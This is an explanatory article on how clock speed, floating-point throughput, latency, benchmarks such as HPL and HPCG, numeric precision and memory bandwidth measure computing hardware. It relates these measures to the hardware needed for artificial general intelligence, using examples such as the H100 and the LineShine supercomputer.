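# Clock speed and computational throughput as measures of hardware capacity for artificial general intelligence

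## What it means for a computer to be fast

Clock speed and computational throughput both measure how fast a computer is. Clock speed is the rate at which a chip's timing signal ticks, and throughput is the amount of work a machine finishes each second. People use both to judge whether hardware is powerful enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can. The answers can differ by factors of millions, depending on the measure.

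Whether a chip is faster than the brain depends on how speed is measured. According to the blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, synapses, the junctions through which brain cells signal to each other, typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while the clock in a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second. By that measure, the chip is at least ten million times faster. But the post also cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, roughly as many as a single H100, an AI chip that Nvidia announced in 2022.

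Both comparisons can be true, because clock speed doesn't measure how much work is done in each cycle. The brain has something like 100 billion slow cells working at once, while the chip has far fewer working parts, each much faster.

### Ticks and operations

A processor contains billions of tiny switches that have to change state in step. A circuit called the clock coordinates them with a signal that rises and falls at a steady rate. One rise and fall is a cycle, and clock speed is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz. At one gigahertz, or a billion hertz, each cycle lasts a billionth of a second.

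A cycle is a unit of time, and how much arithmetic fits into it depends on the machine. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, ran at 100,000 cycles a second in 1945 and needed about 260 of them for one multiplication. In the H100 many operations share each cycle. NVIDIA (2022) gave the chip 528 "tensor cores", circuits that multiply and add small blocks of numbers, and a combined rate of about 10^15 operations a second. A commenter under the blog post puts the clock at 1.755 gigahertz. Dividing the rate by the clock gives some 570,000 operations per tick, or roughly a thousand in each tensor core. So from ENIAC to the H100 clock speed rose by a factor of about 18,000, and work per cycle by a factor of more than 100 million. (The comparison is not a clean one, since the H100 figure is for much shorter numbers.)

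The operations here are floating-point operations. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, a string of digits multiplied by a base raised to a power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) counts one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers as one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the rate at which a computer performs it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper that models how states compete over AI, calls the amount a "stock" and the rate a "flow". A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a full day of 86,400 seconds performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and a machine a tenth as fast needs ten days to do the same. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for training an AI model,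 which is an amount, so it applies equally whether the training took a week or a year.

The notation for computing power is inconsistent, so readers have to check whether a figure is a count of operations or a rate per second. The online guide *How to Scale Your Model* notes that many sources write "FLOPs" for operations per second, while the guide itself uses the term for a count. When NVIDIA announced that 256 linked H100s could supply "one exaFLOP", it meant a rate. The word "compute" is also ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, says it can refer to a measured rate of calculation or to the hardware itself.

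The numbers are large enough to need prefixes, each a thousand times the one before. The examples are peak figures, which assume that every arithmetic unit is always busy.

| Prefix | Power of ten | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| giga | 10^9 | billion | The H100's clock: about 1.8 gigahertz |
| tera | 10^12 | trillion | One H100 on 32-bit numbers: 67 teraFLOP/s |
| peta | 10^15 | quadrillion | One H100 on 16-bit numbers: about 1 petaFLOP/s |
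| exa | 10^18 | quintillion | 256 linked H100s on 8-bit numbers, skipping some zeros: about 1 exaFLOP/s |

The same chip can have two very different speed ratings depending on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a FLOP/s figure means little without the precision.

### Latency and throughput

A bakery oven that bakes sixty loaves in forty minutes produces ninety loaves an hour, or one every forty seconds on average. But each loaf still takes forty minutes to bake. The forty minutes is the latency, the delay between starting a task and having its result, and the ninety loaves an hour is the throughput. A second oven doubles the throughput without changing the latency.

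A computer can produce results often even if each one takes a long time to compute. *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, a post about how quickly a language model can produce its next piece of text, gives the example of a machine that runs 1,000 such computations side by side, each taking one second. The post's answer to "how fast" is one second, even though a result appears every millisecond on average. The millisecond figure is useful to someone with 1,000 separate questions but irrelevant to someone with only one.

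The structure of a task determines whether extra hardware shortens the wait. Sixty loaves can bake at the same time because no loaf depends on another, so this work is parallel. Mixing, rising and baking are serial because each stage needs the result of the one before, and adding bakers doesn't remove the wait for the dough to rise.

The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that have to follow one another. Adding two lists of a million numbers, item by item, has a depth of one, because no addition needs the result of any other and a machine with a million adders could do them all in a single step. A weather simulation that advances one minute at a time has a depth of at least 1,440 for each simulated day. Many processors can share out the map within each simulated minute, but none of them can start on 12:02 until 12:01 is complete. A FLOP count doesn't measure serial depth.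 A shallow program and a deep one can contain the same number of operations, but the deep one will take far longer on a machine with many slow processors.

### What a neural network computes

Almost all the systems that people now discuss as steps towards AGI are neural networks, and a neural network resembles the weather simulation more than the list. It consists of layers. The first layer takes in numbers that represent the input, transforms them and passes the results to the next layer, and so on to the last. The network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how strongly each value in one layer affects each value in the next.

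Most of the work inside a layer is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, which here are weights. To get one item of the layer's output, the machine multiplies each number in the input by the matching weight in one row of the table and adds up the products. With P numbers in the input, this takes about 2P FLOP, half multiplications and half additions, so a table with N rows takes about 2NP. An input of 10,000 numbers and a table of 10,000 rows take about 200 million FLOP. No row's result depends on another's, so a chip can work on as many rows at once as it has circuits for. The layers must run in order, because each takes the previous layer's output as its input. A network therefore has a very large number of operations that can run at once and a moderate number of steps that must run in sequence, which suits a chip that does hundreds of thousands of operations per tick.

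Matrix multiplication also suits the hardware because the arithmetic grows faster than the data to be moved. Doubling the sides of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. So the bigger the multiplication, the easier it is to keep the arithmetic units busy rather than waiting for data from memory. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives this as a large part of the reason AI developers build models out of matrix multiplications.

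Language models take in and produce text as tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about three-quarters of an English word, with the warning that the ratio shifts with the language and with the model. One run of an input through all the layers is a forward pass, and when a model is writing, each pass usually produces one new token. The cost is easy to estimate. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP for each token. (The rule leaves out the cost of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which matters for very long texts. And some models send each token through only part of the network, in which case only the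 active parameters count.)

Dividing an H100's 10^15 FLOP/s by the 2 × 10^11 FLOP that a model needs per token gives 5,000 tokens a second, but a single user sees far fewer. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 forward passes in a row, each of which runs through a series of layers. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a typical large model of its time could produce about 50 tokens a second in sequence. The rest of the chip's capacity goes to other people's requests, which it can handle in the same passes.

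*Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a personal blog, calculates that a rack of current chips would produce about 128,000 tokens a second, assuming it serves about 2,000 requests together at about 64 steps a second. The total is the blogger's own arithmetic, not a measurement. On these assumptions, the rack's throughput is about 2,000 times the speed that any one user sees. Which figure counts as the AI's speed depends on whether the job is one long chain of thought or 2,000 short ones. The distinction has become more important because reasoning models, as OpenAI explains, produce internal tokens before the visible answer begins, and the user has to wait for those too.

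### Training and inference

Inference is running a finished model, and training is the process that produces the model. During training, the developer feeds in data, and an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. Working backwards through the network to calculate those contributions takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 2 for inference.

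Most of the difference comes from the quantity of data rather than the factor of three. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on, say, 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take one H100 about 190 years at its peak rate. Developers therefore use many chips at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Much smaller systems also need far more computation to train than to run. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

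Training and inference also place different demands on hardware. In training, the text already exists, so the hardware can process all the tokens of many passages at once, and throughput matters most. In inference, the model must produce each token before it can start on the next. *All About Transformer Inference*, another chapter of the same online guide, calls inference "much less forgiving than training" because there is less work to batch together and delay matters far more. A data centre that is excellent for training may therefore be no faster than a much smaller one at answering a single user.

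### What the hardware would have to do

AGI has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition affects how much hardware seems necessary. The working definition here is an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can. This is more demanding than "general-purpose AI", the term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses for systems that can perform a variety of tasks, as many existing systems can. Carlsmith sets a higher bar, the full set of cognitive tasks that the human brain can perform.

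His examples of such tasks have deadlines. One is to read a description of a complex software problem and produce working code within an hour. Another is to review, within a week, a paper submitted to *Nature*. The deadlines make latency part of the definition. A machine that took ten years over each review but worked on a million of them at once would have enormous throughput and still fail the test. Most definitions of AGI, including "about as well as people can", are vague about latency, though it seems fair to read that one as including "in a useful amount of time".

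The question of whether computers are powerful enough for AGI has three parts. The first is whether clock speed, operations per second, or something else, such as the speed at which a machine moves data, tracks its capacity for this kind of work. Carlsmith uses FLOP/s but warns that arithmetic units sit idle if the machine cannot store the information they need or deliver it in time. The second is how much of the right quantity would be enough. If existing machines already have enough, the third is whether the obstacle is finding the right program to run on them rather than hardware.

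## Clock speed: what it measures and why it stopped rising

The fastest machine in the November 2026 edition of TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen, China. Its processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, less than half the 3.8 gigahertz that Intel's Pentium 4 desktop chip reached in 2004.

### Inside a cycle

A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, small banks of memory cells next to the arithmetic circuits. When the clock ticks, the registers send their contents as voltages into a network of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. The gates switch one after another until the result settles, and at the next tick another set of registers captures it. If that tick came too early, the registers would capture a half-finished result. So a cycle, the time between ticks, has to be longer than the slowest chain of gates between any two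 sets of registers takes to settle.

Engineers can shorten the clock cycle by making the gates faster or by putting fewer gates between registers. The second method divides the work of each instruction into more stages of a pipeline, which works like an assembly line, with a different instruction in each stage. Shorter stages allow a faster clock, but each instruction then takes more cycles to finish.

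*CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues) collected data on 790 processors from four decades. Intel's 80386, from 1985, had a two-stage pipeline, while a late version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30 stages. The paper estimates that if clock speeds had risen only as much as gate speeds, processors at the time it was written would have run at about 500 megahertz. Much of the historical rise in clock speed therefore came from dividing the same work into more, shorter pipeline stages.

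### How much work fits into a cycle

A chip's peak performance depends on two other numbers besides the clock:

peak FLOP/s = cores × FLOP per core per cycle × clock speed

A core is a complete processor, and a modern chip can hold hundreds. The middle term depends on how many arithmetic units each core has and how many numbers each unit handles at once (its width).

The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, ninth in the ranking, shows where the middle term comes from. Its A64FX chip has 512-bit vector units, which apply one operation to eight 64-bit numbers at once. According to *Lattice QCD on upcoming Arm architectures* (2019), each core can carry out two "fused multiply-add" instructions per cycle. Each instruction counts as two operations per number, a multiplication and an addition, so a core does 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 FLOP per cycle. At 2.2 gigahertz that is 70.4 billion FLOP/s, the same figure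 that *At the Locus of Performance* (2022) gives for the core.

LineShine's chip, the LX2, adds a matrix unit to each core. The unit takes two lists of eight numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and adds the 64 products to 64 running totals. That makes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 FLOP, in one instruction. If each core completes one such instruction per cycle, the formula gives:

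13,789,440 cores × 128 FLOP per cycle × 1.55 × 10^9 cycles per second = 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s

This matches the peak that TOP500 lists. (On the ranking's own benchmark, LineShine sustained about 80% of it.)

The 128 is inferred from other published figures. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives a peak of 60.3 trillion FLOP/s for one LX2 with 304 cores, and dividing that by the number of cores and a clock of 1.55 gigahertz gives almost exactly 128. The design of the matrix unit also supports this figure. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage area 64 bytes wide, which holds eight 64-bit numbers. Apple's M4 chip has a unit that follows the same Arm specification, and *Hello SME! Generating Fast Matrix Multiplication Kernels Using the Scalable Matrix Extension* (2024) counts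 128 operations for its eight-by-eight instruction. Wang and colleagues give the LX2's clock as 1.6 gigahertz, but using that figure gives 124, which doesn't fit an eight-by-eight unit, so the published peak was probably calculated with 1.55.

Fugaku and LineShine do their arithmetic on ordinary processor cores, without separate accelerators. So did Sunway TaihuLight, which led the ranking in 2017, the last Chinese machine to do so before LineShine. The formula therefore allows a direct comparison of the three.

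| Machine | Cores | FLOP per core per cycle | Clock | Peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight | 10,649,600 | 8 (in most cores) | 1.45 GHz | 0.125 × 10^18 |
| Fugaku | 7,630,848 | 32 | 2.2 GHz | 0.537 × 10^18 |
| LineShine | 13,789,440 | 128 | 1.55 GHz | 2.736 × 10^18 |

LineShine's clock is only 7% faster than TaihuLight's, but its peak throughput is about 22 times as high. Nearly all of that difference comes from each core doing 16 times as much work per cycle. LineShine's clock is 30% slower than Fugaku's, yet its peak throughput is five times as high.

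A wide unit can make a program much faster, but only if the program can fill it. *Hello SME!* reports that one of the M4's fast cores reached 56 billion FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers with vector instructions and 503 billion with matrix instructions. Wang and colleagues worked on a program that simulates seismic waves. In its usual setting, the program multiplies five-by-five tables of numbers, while the LX2's unit has room for sixteen by sixteen at 32-bit precision, so most of the unit would be idle. They rearranged the work to fill more of the unit and changed how the program shares memory between cores. The whole program then ran four to six times as fast as the original code on the same chip.

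### The clocks of the ten fastest machines

TOP500 lists the processor clocks of its top ten machines, in order of rank, as 1.55, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4, 3.0, 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2 and 3.1 gigahertz. The top-ranked machine has the slowest clock, and the tenth-ranked machine has the fastest. Clock speed rises with each step down from first place to fifth.

Eight of the ten machines do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that specialise in doing many operations at once. Only LineShine and Fugaku rely on their main processors. The ranking doesn't list the accelerators' clock speeds, so it isn't evidence that slow clocks make supercomputers fast. In Frontier, the machine in third place, each node (one of the units that make up a supercomputer) has a peak of 214 trillion FLOP/s, according to Dongarra's figures. The main processor, which has the listed 2-gigahertz clock, supplies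 2 trillion of that, or about 1%, and four accelerators supply the rest.

Even for the main processors, the listed clock speed is only an advertised rate. Many chips can run faster for a while if they stay cool enough, and TOP500 warns readers to allow for this "turbo" rate when judging a machine's efficiency.

### Why clocks stopped rising

For decades, each new generation of chips had a much faster clock. Each generation had smaller transistors, and engineers named it after the size of its smallest features in nanometres. TU Wien's *CPU clock speed* lists the fastest clock that each family of desktop chips reached in each generation. Clocks roughly doubled with each generation from 500 to 180 nanometres, but then the gains shrank. The Pentium 4 reached 2.0 gigahertz at 180 nanometres, 3.5 at 130 and 3.8 at 90. It stayed at 3.8 at 65 nanometres, and Intel's next desktop chips, also made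 at 65 nanometres, reached only 3.0.

Danowitz and colleagues date the stall in clock speed to 2000, but the Pentium 4 figures suggest that the fastest clock speeds kept rising until about 2005.

The cause was heat. Every wire and gate in a chip has some capacitance, which means that it has to take in a little electric charge before its voltage can change. Each time the chip charges a wire and drains it again, it turns a little energy into heat. The total is the dynamic power, for which Gonzalez (1997), in *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS*, gives a formula with four terms:

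dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the share of the circuit that switches in an average cycle, and frequency is the clock speed. Doubling the clock speed doubles the power if nothing else changes. Voltage matters more because power depends on its square, so cutting voltage by 30% roughly halves the power.

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. Their rule, now known as Dennard scaling, is to reduce the voltage in proportion to the transistor's dimensions. Halving every dimension then halves the capacitance and the voltage and lets the transistor switch twice as fast. Power is proportional to the capacitance, the square of the voltage and the switching frequency, so the power per transistor falls to ½ × ¼ × 2 = ¼. Since four of the new transistors fit into the space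 of one old one, each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before, even with the clock running twice as fast.

Manufacturers departed from the rule well before clock speeds stalled. Horowitz (2014) found that in the 1990s voltage fell only with the square root of feature size, while clock speed rose with its inverse square. The table shows the effects of halving a chip's feature size under the rule and under the 1990s trend.

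| | Dennard's rule | Chips of the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Voltage | × 0.5 | × 0.7 |
| Clock speed | × 2 | × 4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.25 | × 1 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 4 | × 4 |
| Power per square millimetre | × 1 | × 4 |

The extra heat was manageable at first because early chips ran cool. Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, according to Danowitz and colleagues, features shrank by a factor of 16, voltage fell by a factor of about four and clock speed rose by a factor of 200. By the power formula, heat per square millimetre should also have risen by a factor of 200. It rose by a factor of about 32, because designers saved power with techniques such as switching off the clock in idle parts of the chip. Those savings had levelled off by the time of the study.

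The remaining option was to lower the voltage further, but leakage made that impractical. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Some current still leaks through below the threshold, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt that the threshold is lowered. That rate depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so smaller transistors don't help. Leakage was too small to matter while thresholds were high, but by the early 2000s it made up a significant part of a chip's power use. Engineers could no longer lower the threshold much, and lowering the supply voltage alone made the gates slower. The supply voltage therefore stayed near one volt, and raising the clock speed now made the chip hotter.

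Transistors kept getting smaller and more numerous, though, and manufacturers used them for more cores and wider arithmetic units. By the power formula, if a core can run at half the clock on 70% of the voltage, its dynamic power falls to 0.5 × 0.49, or about a quarter. Two of these cores can then do the work of the original with about half the power, provided that the work can be split between them. Making a single core bigger brings smaller gains. Danowitz and colleagues found that, after correcting for better manufacturing, performance grew with about the 0.37th power of the number of transistors, so a core with twice as many transistors was only about 30% faster.

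Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from a standard processor test between 2017 and 2024. Scores kept improving throughout, although clock speeds had stopped increasing. A few recent desktop chips reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, which is 1.6 times the Pentium 4's top speed two decades earlier. In the two decades before the stall, clock speeds rose by a factor of about 200.

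### How far a signal can travel in one cycle

Even a chip that gave off no heat would face a limit from the speed of light. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so in one clock cycle it covers about 19 centimetres at 1.55 gigahertz, 3 centimetres (about the width of a large chip) at 10 gigahertz, and 3 millimetres at 100 gigahertz. Signals in wires are slower. If one part of a machine has to send a request to another and get an answer within a single cycle, the other part can be only half as far away.

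This isn't what stopped clocks in 2005, when a chip was much smaller than the 8 centimetres that light covers in one of the Pentium 4's cycles. Nor does it forbid faster clocks outright, since engineers can let a signal take several cycles to cross a chip. What it limits is how much of a machine can act together within one tick. LineShine fills more than 90 cabinets, and a message takes 1.07 microseconds for a single hop through its network, according to Dongarra. That is about 1,660 cycles, in which each core could in principle do more than 200,000 operations. (Distance explains only part of the delay. Light would travel 320 metres in that time, so most of it must come from the network equipment.)

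### What clock speed still tells

If two chips have the same design, the one with the higher clock speed is faster at nearly everything, because each step inside the processor takes less time. A cycle lasts 0.5 nanoseconds at 2 gigahertz and 0.4 nanoseconds at 2.5 gigahertz, so a calculation that needs a billion cycles in sequence takes 0.5 seconds at the lower speed and 0.4 seconds at the higher.

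According to *Hello SME!*, the M4's matrix unit takes four cycles to deliver the result of a matrix instruction on 32-bit numbers, although it can start a new one every cycle. It reaches full speed only with at least four independent instructions in progress. If each instruction needs the result of the one before, the unit finishes one every four cycles and runs at a quarter of its peak speed. Of the factors in the peak-performance formula, only a higher clock speed makes such a chain of instructions run faster.

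A faster clock speeds up work on the chip but not access to main memory, where delays have fallen only slowly, so the processor waits more cycles for data. Danowitz and colleagues note that doubling the clock speed therefore doesn't usually double performance. By their rule of thumb, a chip with twice the clock speed needs four times as much cache, the fast memory on the chip, to avoid spending a larger share of its time waiting.

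## Operations per second and the benchmarks that measure them

A processor does no arithmetic while it waits for data, so the FLOP/s that a machine achieves depends on the program it runs. To measure a sustained rate, engineers time a program that needs a known number of operations, then divide that number by the running time. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine's results on three such programs, called benchmarks, and the highest result is 360 times the lowest.

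| Measure | What it involves | LineShine, exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak | Every 64-bit unit always busy | 2.736 |
| HPL | Dense equations, 64-bit numbers | 2.198 |
| HPCG | Sparse equations, 64-bit numbers | 0.022 |
| HPL-MxP | Dense equations, mostly 16-bit numbers | 7.92 |

### Dense equations: HPL

In High Performance Linpack (HPL), the benchmark behind the TOP500 ranking, a machine solves a dense system of linear equations, meaning that every unknown appears in every equation. The system has millions of unknowns, which the program eliminates one after another by subtracting multiples of one equation from the rest. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of operations as about ⅔N³ for N unknowns.

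LineShine's run had 37,647,359 unknowns, according to Dongarra. Solving for them takes about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or four and a half hours at 2.198 exaFLOP/s. The coefficients alone, at eight bytes each, fill 11.3 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory.

Most of HPL's work is matrix multiplication, in which the arithmetic grows faster than the data, so HPL comes closer to a machine's peak than most programs do. The share of peak still varies between machines. LineShine sustained 80% and Aurora, the fourth-ranked machine, 51%. El Capitan has the highest peak, at 2.821 exaFLOP/s in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), but ranks second to LineShine because it sustained only 64% of that peak.

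Some of the loss comes from linking many processors. Goto and colleagues measured 139 trillion FLOP/s on a single Aurora node, while 9,234 nodes working together averaged about 110 trillion each. As a run goes on, fewer equations remain, so the nodes have less multiplication to do while they wait for each other's messages.

### Sparse equations: HPCG

In a simulation of heat flowing through a block of metal, the temperature at each point depends directly only on the points next to it. The equations are therefore sparse, meaning that nearly all the coefficients are zero, and the program stores only the non-zero ones. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) uses equations of this kind. Each has at most 27 non-zero coefficients, one for the point itself and 26 for its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. The program starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it.

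When HPCG multiplies the coefficients by the current guess, the processor uses each coefficient for one multiplication and one addition, then needs the next one from memory. In HPL, it can use a number many times after fetching it. HPCG's documentation also lists steps whose speed depends on delay. In one, each result depends on others that the processor has only just calculated. In another, every processor in the machine has to contribute to a single total before the program can continue.

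LineShine's HPCG score is 1% of its HPL score. It still has the highest HPCG score of any machine, but Fugaku reaches 73% of that score with only a fifth of LineShine's HPL score. HPC7, an Italian oil company's machine, beats Aurora on HPCG with little more than half of Aurora's HPL score.

HPCG's developers describe the two benchmarks as "bookends", with HPL as an optimistic target and HPCG as a lower bound for many programs. A simulation of a network of 86 billion brain cells falls near the lower end. According to Dongarra, it ran at 0.024 exaFLOP/s on about four-fifths of LineShine's nodes, which is 1.1% of those nodes' combined peak speed.

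### Mixed precision: HPL-MxP

Like HPL, HPL-MxP aims to solve a dense system of equations to 64-bit accuracy, but the machine can do most of the arithmetic with shorter numbers. It first runs the elimination in low precision, which gives an approximate answer quickly. It then substitutes that answer into the equations, calculates in 64 bits how far apart the two sides of each one are, and uses the stored results of the elimination to compute a correction. It repeats the substitution and correction until the answer is accurate enough.

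The benchmark score is the number of operations in the ordinary elimination method divided by the total time, including the time spent on corrections. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) therefore warn in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that the results are "not the traditional flop/s". LineShine's score of 7.92 exaFLOP/s means that it solved the system as fast as a machine sustaining 7.92 exaFLOP/s using the ordinary elimination method, not that it performed that many 64-bit operations per second.

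LineShine's HPL-MxP score is 3.6 times its HPL score. The ratio is higher for machines built on accelerators, at 9.2 for El Capitan and 11.5 for Aurora. In the Aurora runs in Goto and colleagues' paper, the mixed-precision problem had eight times as many counted operations as the 64-bit problem. Based on the scores, it took about 3.1 hours to solve, compared with 4.4 hours for the 64-bit problem.

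Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* attributes LineShine's small gain largely to its lack of accelerators. The LX2 chip's 16-bit rate is 241.2 trillion FLOP/s, only four times its 64-bit rate of 60.3 trillion, so a gain of 3.6 times is close to the most the chip allows. The accelerators in the other machines have a much higher ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit capacity.

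The technical note *HPL MxP* criticises the benchmark because a machine can score well just by being very fast at low precision. In a large run, the elimination takes nearly all the time, so moving that step from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the score, although the machine solves the same problem to the same accuracy. Entries using 8-bit numbers began to appear in late 2025, and the organisers then required at least 16 bits.

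That weakness matters less for judging how well a machine would train a neural network, since training also consists mainly of low-precision matrix multiplication. *Precision vs. Flop/s Performance* lists three scientific programs that ran on nearly all of Aurora. A quantum physics calculation in 64-bit numbers reached 0.71 exaFLOP/s, one that mixed 64-, 32- and 16-bit numbers reached 1.87, and an AI weather model in 32- and 16-bit numbers reached 10.2. The programs differ in more than precision, but HPL is the better guide to performance on the 64-bit calculation, and HPL-MxP is the better guide for the weather model.

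### Precision and advertised speeds

A 64-bit floating-point number (FP64) holds about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number (FP16) holds about three. A 4-bit number (FP4) has only 16 possible bit patterns, so software that uses FP4 also stores a scaling factor for each small group of numbers. Dongarra and Luszczek note that physical simulations need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, while 32 bits or fewer are enough for machine learning.

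Shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply, less memory to store and less time to move. A multiplier circuit combines each digit of one number with each digit of the other, so halving the digits in both cuts the circuitry to about a quarter. Chip designers decide how much of a chip to devote to each precision, and designers of AI chips have favored the shorter formats.

NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin, a chip that it began shipping in 2026, show how far this has gone.

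| Precision | Peak FLOP/s of one Rubin chip | Multiple of FP64 |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 33 × 10^12 | 1 |
| FP32 | 130 × 10^12 | 4 |
| FP16 | 4 × 10^15 | 121 |
| FP8 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 530 |
| FP4, dense | 35 × 10^15 | 1,061 |
| FP4, sparse | 50 × 10^15 | 1,515 |

The last row gives a "sparse" rating, which counts operations that the chip skips. The chip can skip them because they multiply by zero and add the result, which changes nothing. The rating applies only if the model has enough zeros in positions that the hardware can use. A dense rating doesn't have this condition, so it is safer for comparing chips.

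Manufacturers sometimes list the sparse rating before the dense one. For the GB300, a rack of 72 chips from the generation before Rubin, NVIDIA lists 1,440 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity and 1,080 without. NVIDIA states in a footnote that its figures for the matrix units assume sparsity unless it says otherwise. The same rack is rated at 0.1 petaFLOP/s in FP64, so its highest rating is 14,400 times its lowest.

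Comparisons between AI data centres and supercomputers are unreliable unless both figures use the same precision. NVIDIA advertises a data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips as capable of 2 zettaFLOP/s (2 × 10^21 FLOP/s). That is about 730 times the peak of the supercomputer LineShine, but NVIDIA's figure is for sparse FP4. In FP64, the same chips have a combined peak of 1.3 exaFLOP/s, about half of LineShine's.

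### Memory bandwidth and the roofline

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that a chip can read from or write to its memory each second. The roofline model combines it with peak FLOP/s to estimate how fast a given program can run:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte, also called arithmetic intensity, is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. In the roofline model, attainable speed rises with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The model is named for the shape of this graph. ZeroEntropy's *Arithmetic Intensity* credits it to a 2009 paper by Williams, Waterman and Patterson.

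The slope meets the flat part at peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth. Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks* works this out for the H100, which can do 989 trillion dense FP16 operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. Workloads that do fewer operations per byte are limited by memory bandwidth, so extra arithmetic units would not speed them up.

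The model accounts for most of the gap between LineShine's HPL and HPCG scores. Each HPCG coefficient typically takes up 12 bytes, eight for its value and four to record its position, and the processor does two operations with it. That is one operation for every six bytes. An LX2 can read about 4 trillion bytes a second from its fast memory, so it can do at most about 0.67 trillion of these operations a second, just over 1% of its peak. LineShine has 45,360 of these chips, which gives a ceiling of 0.030 exaFLOP/s for the machine. Its actual score, 0.022, is 73% of that. (The estimate ignores the network and assumes that all the data fits in fast memory.)

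Fugaku's score fits the same explanation. Each of its 158,976 chips can read about 1 trillion bytes a second from memory, so the machine has about 90% of LineShine's memory bandwidth but only a fifth of its peak FLOP/s.

### One token at a time, and many

Generating text with a language model for a single user resembles HPCG more than HPL. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory, and it does only two operations with each weight. With 16-bit weights, that is one operation per byte.

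*Memory-Bound Inference* works through the case of Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters. At 16 bits, its weights occupy 14 billion bytes, and an H100 needs at least 4.2 milliseconds to read them. One user can therefore get no more than about 240 tokens a second. The chip does 3.35 trillion FLOP/s in this case, a third of 1% of its dense peak. (*Memory-Bound Inference* compares the speed with a peak of 1,979 trillion, which is the H100's sparse rating.)

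If the chip serves several users at once, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With ten users, it does ten operations per byte in almost the same time as it takes to serve one user. The table applies the roofline formula to the same model and chip, counting only the weights.

| Users served together | Operations per byte | Attainable FLOP/s | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
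|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.35 × 10^12 | 240 | 240 |
| 10 | 10 | 33.5 × 10^12 | 2,400 | 240 |
| 100 | 100 | 335 × 10^12 | 24,000 | 240 |
| 295 | 295 | 989 × 10^12 | 71,000 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 989 × 10^12 | 71,000 | 71 |

Up to 295 users, memory bandwidth sets the speed, and adding users barely reduces it. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully used, and users have to share their capacity.

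Real systems fall short of this because the weights aren't the only data the chip has to read. To relate a new token to the earlier ones, the chip keeps a key-value cache, which is a set of numbers for every token in the conversation. As imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* points out, users can share the weights, but each has a separate cache. In Llama 2 7B, the cache takes up about half a million bytes per token. Fifty users with 1,000 tokens each add 26 billion bytes to the 14 billion of the weights, so each step takes about 12 milliseconds instead of 4.2. Total throughput falls from about 12,000 tokens a second to about 4,200.

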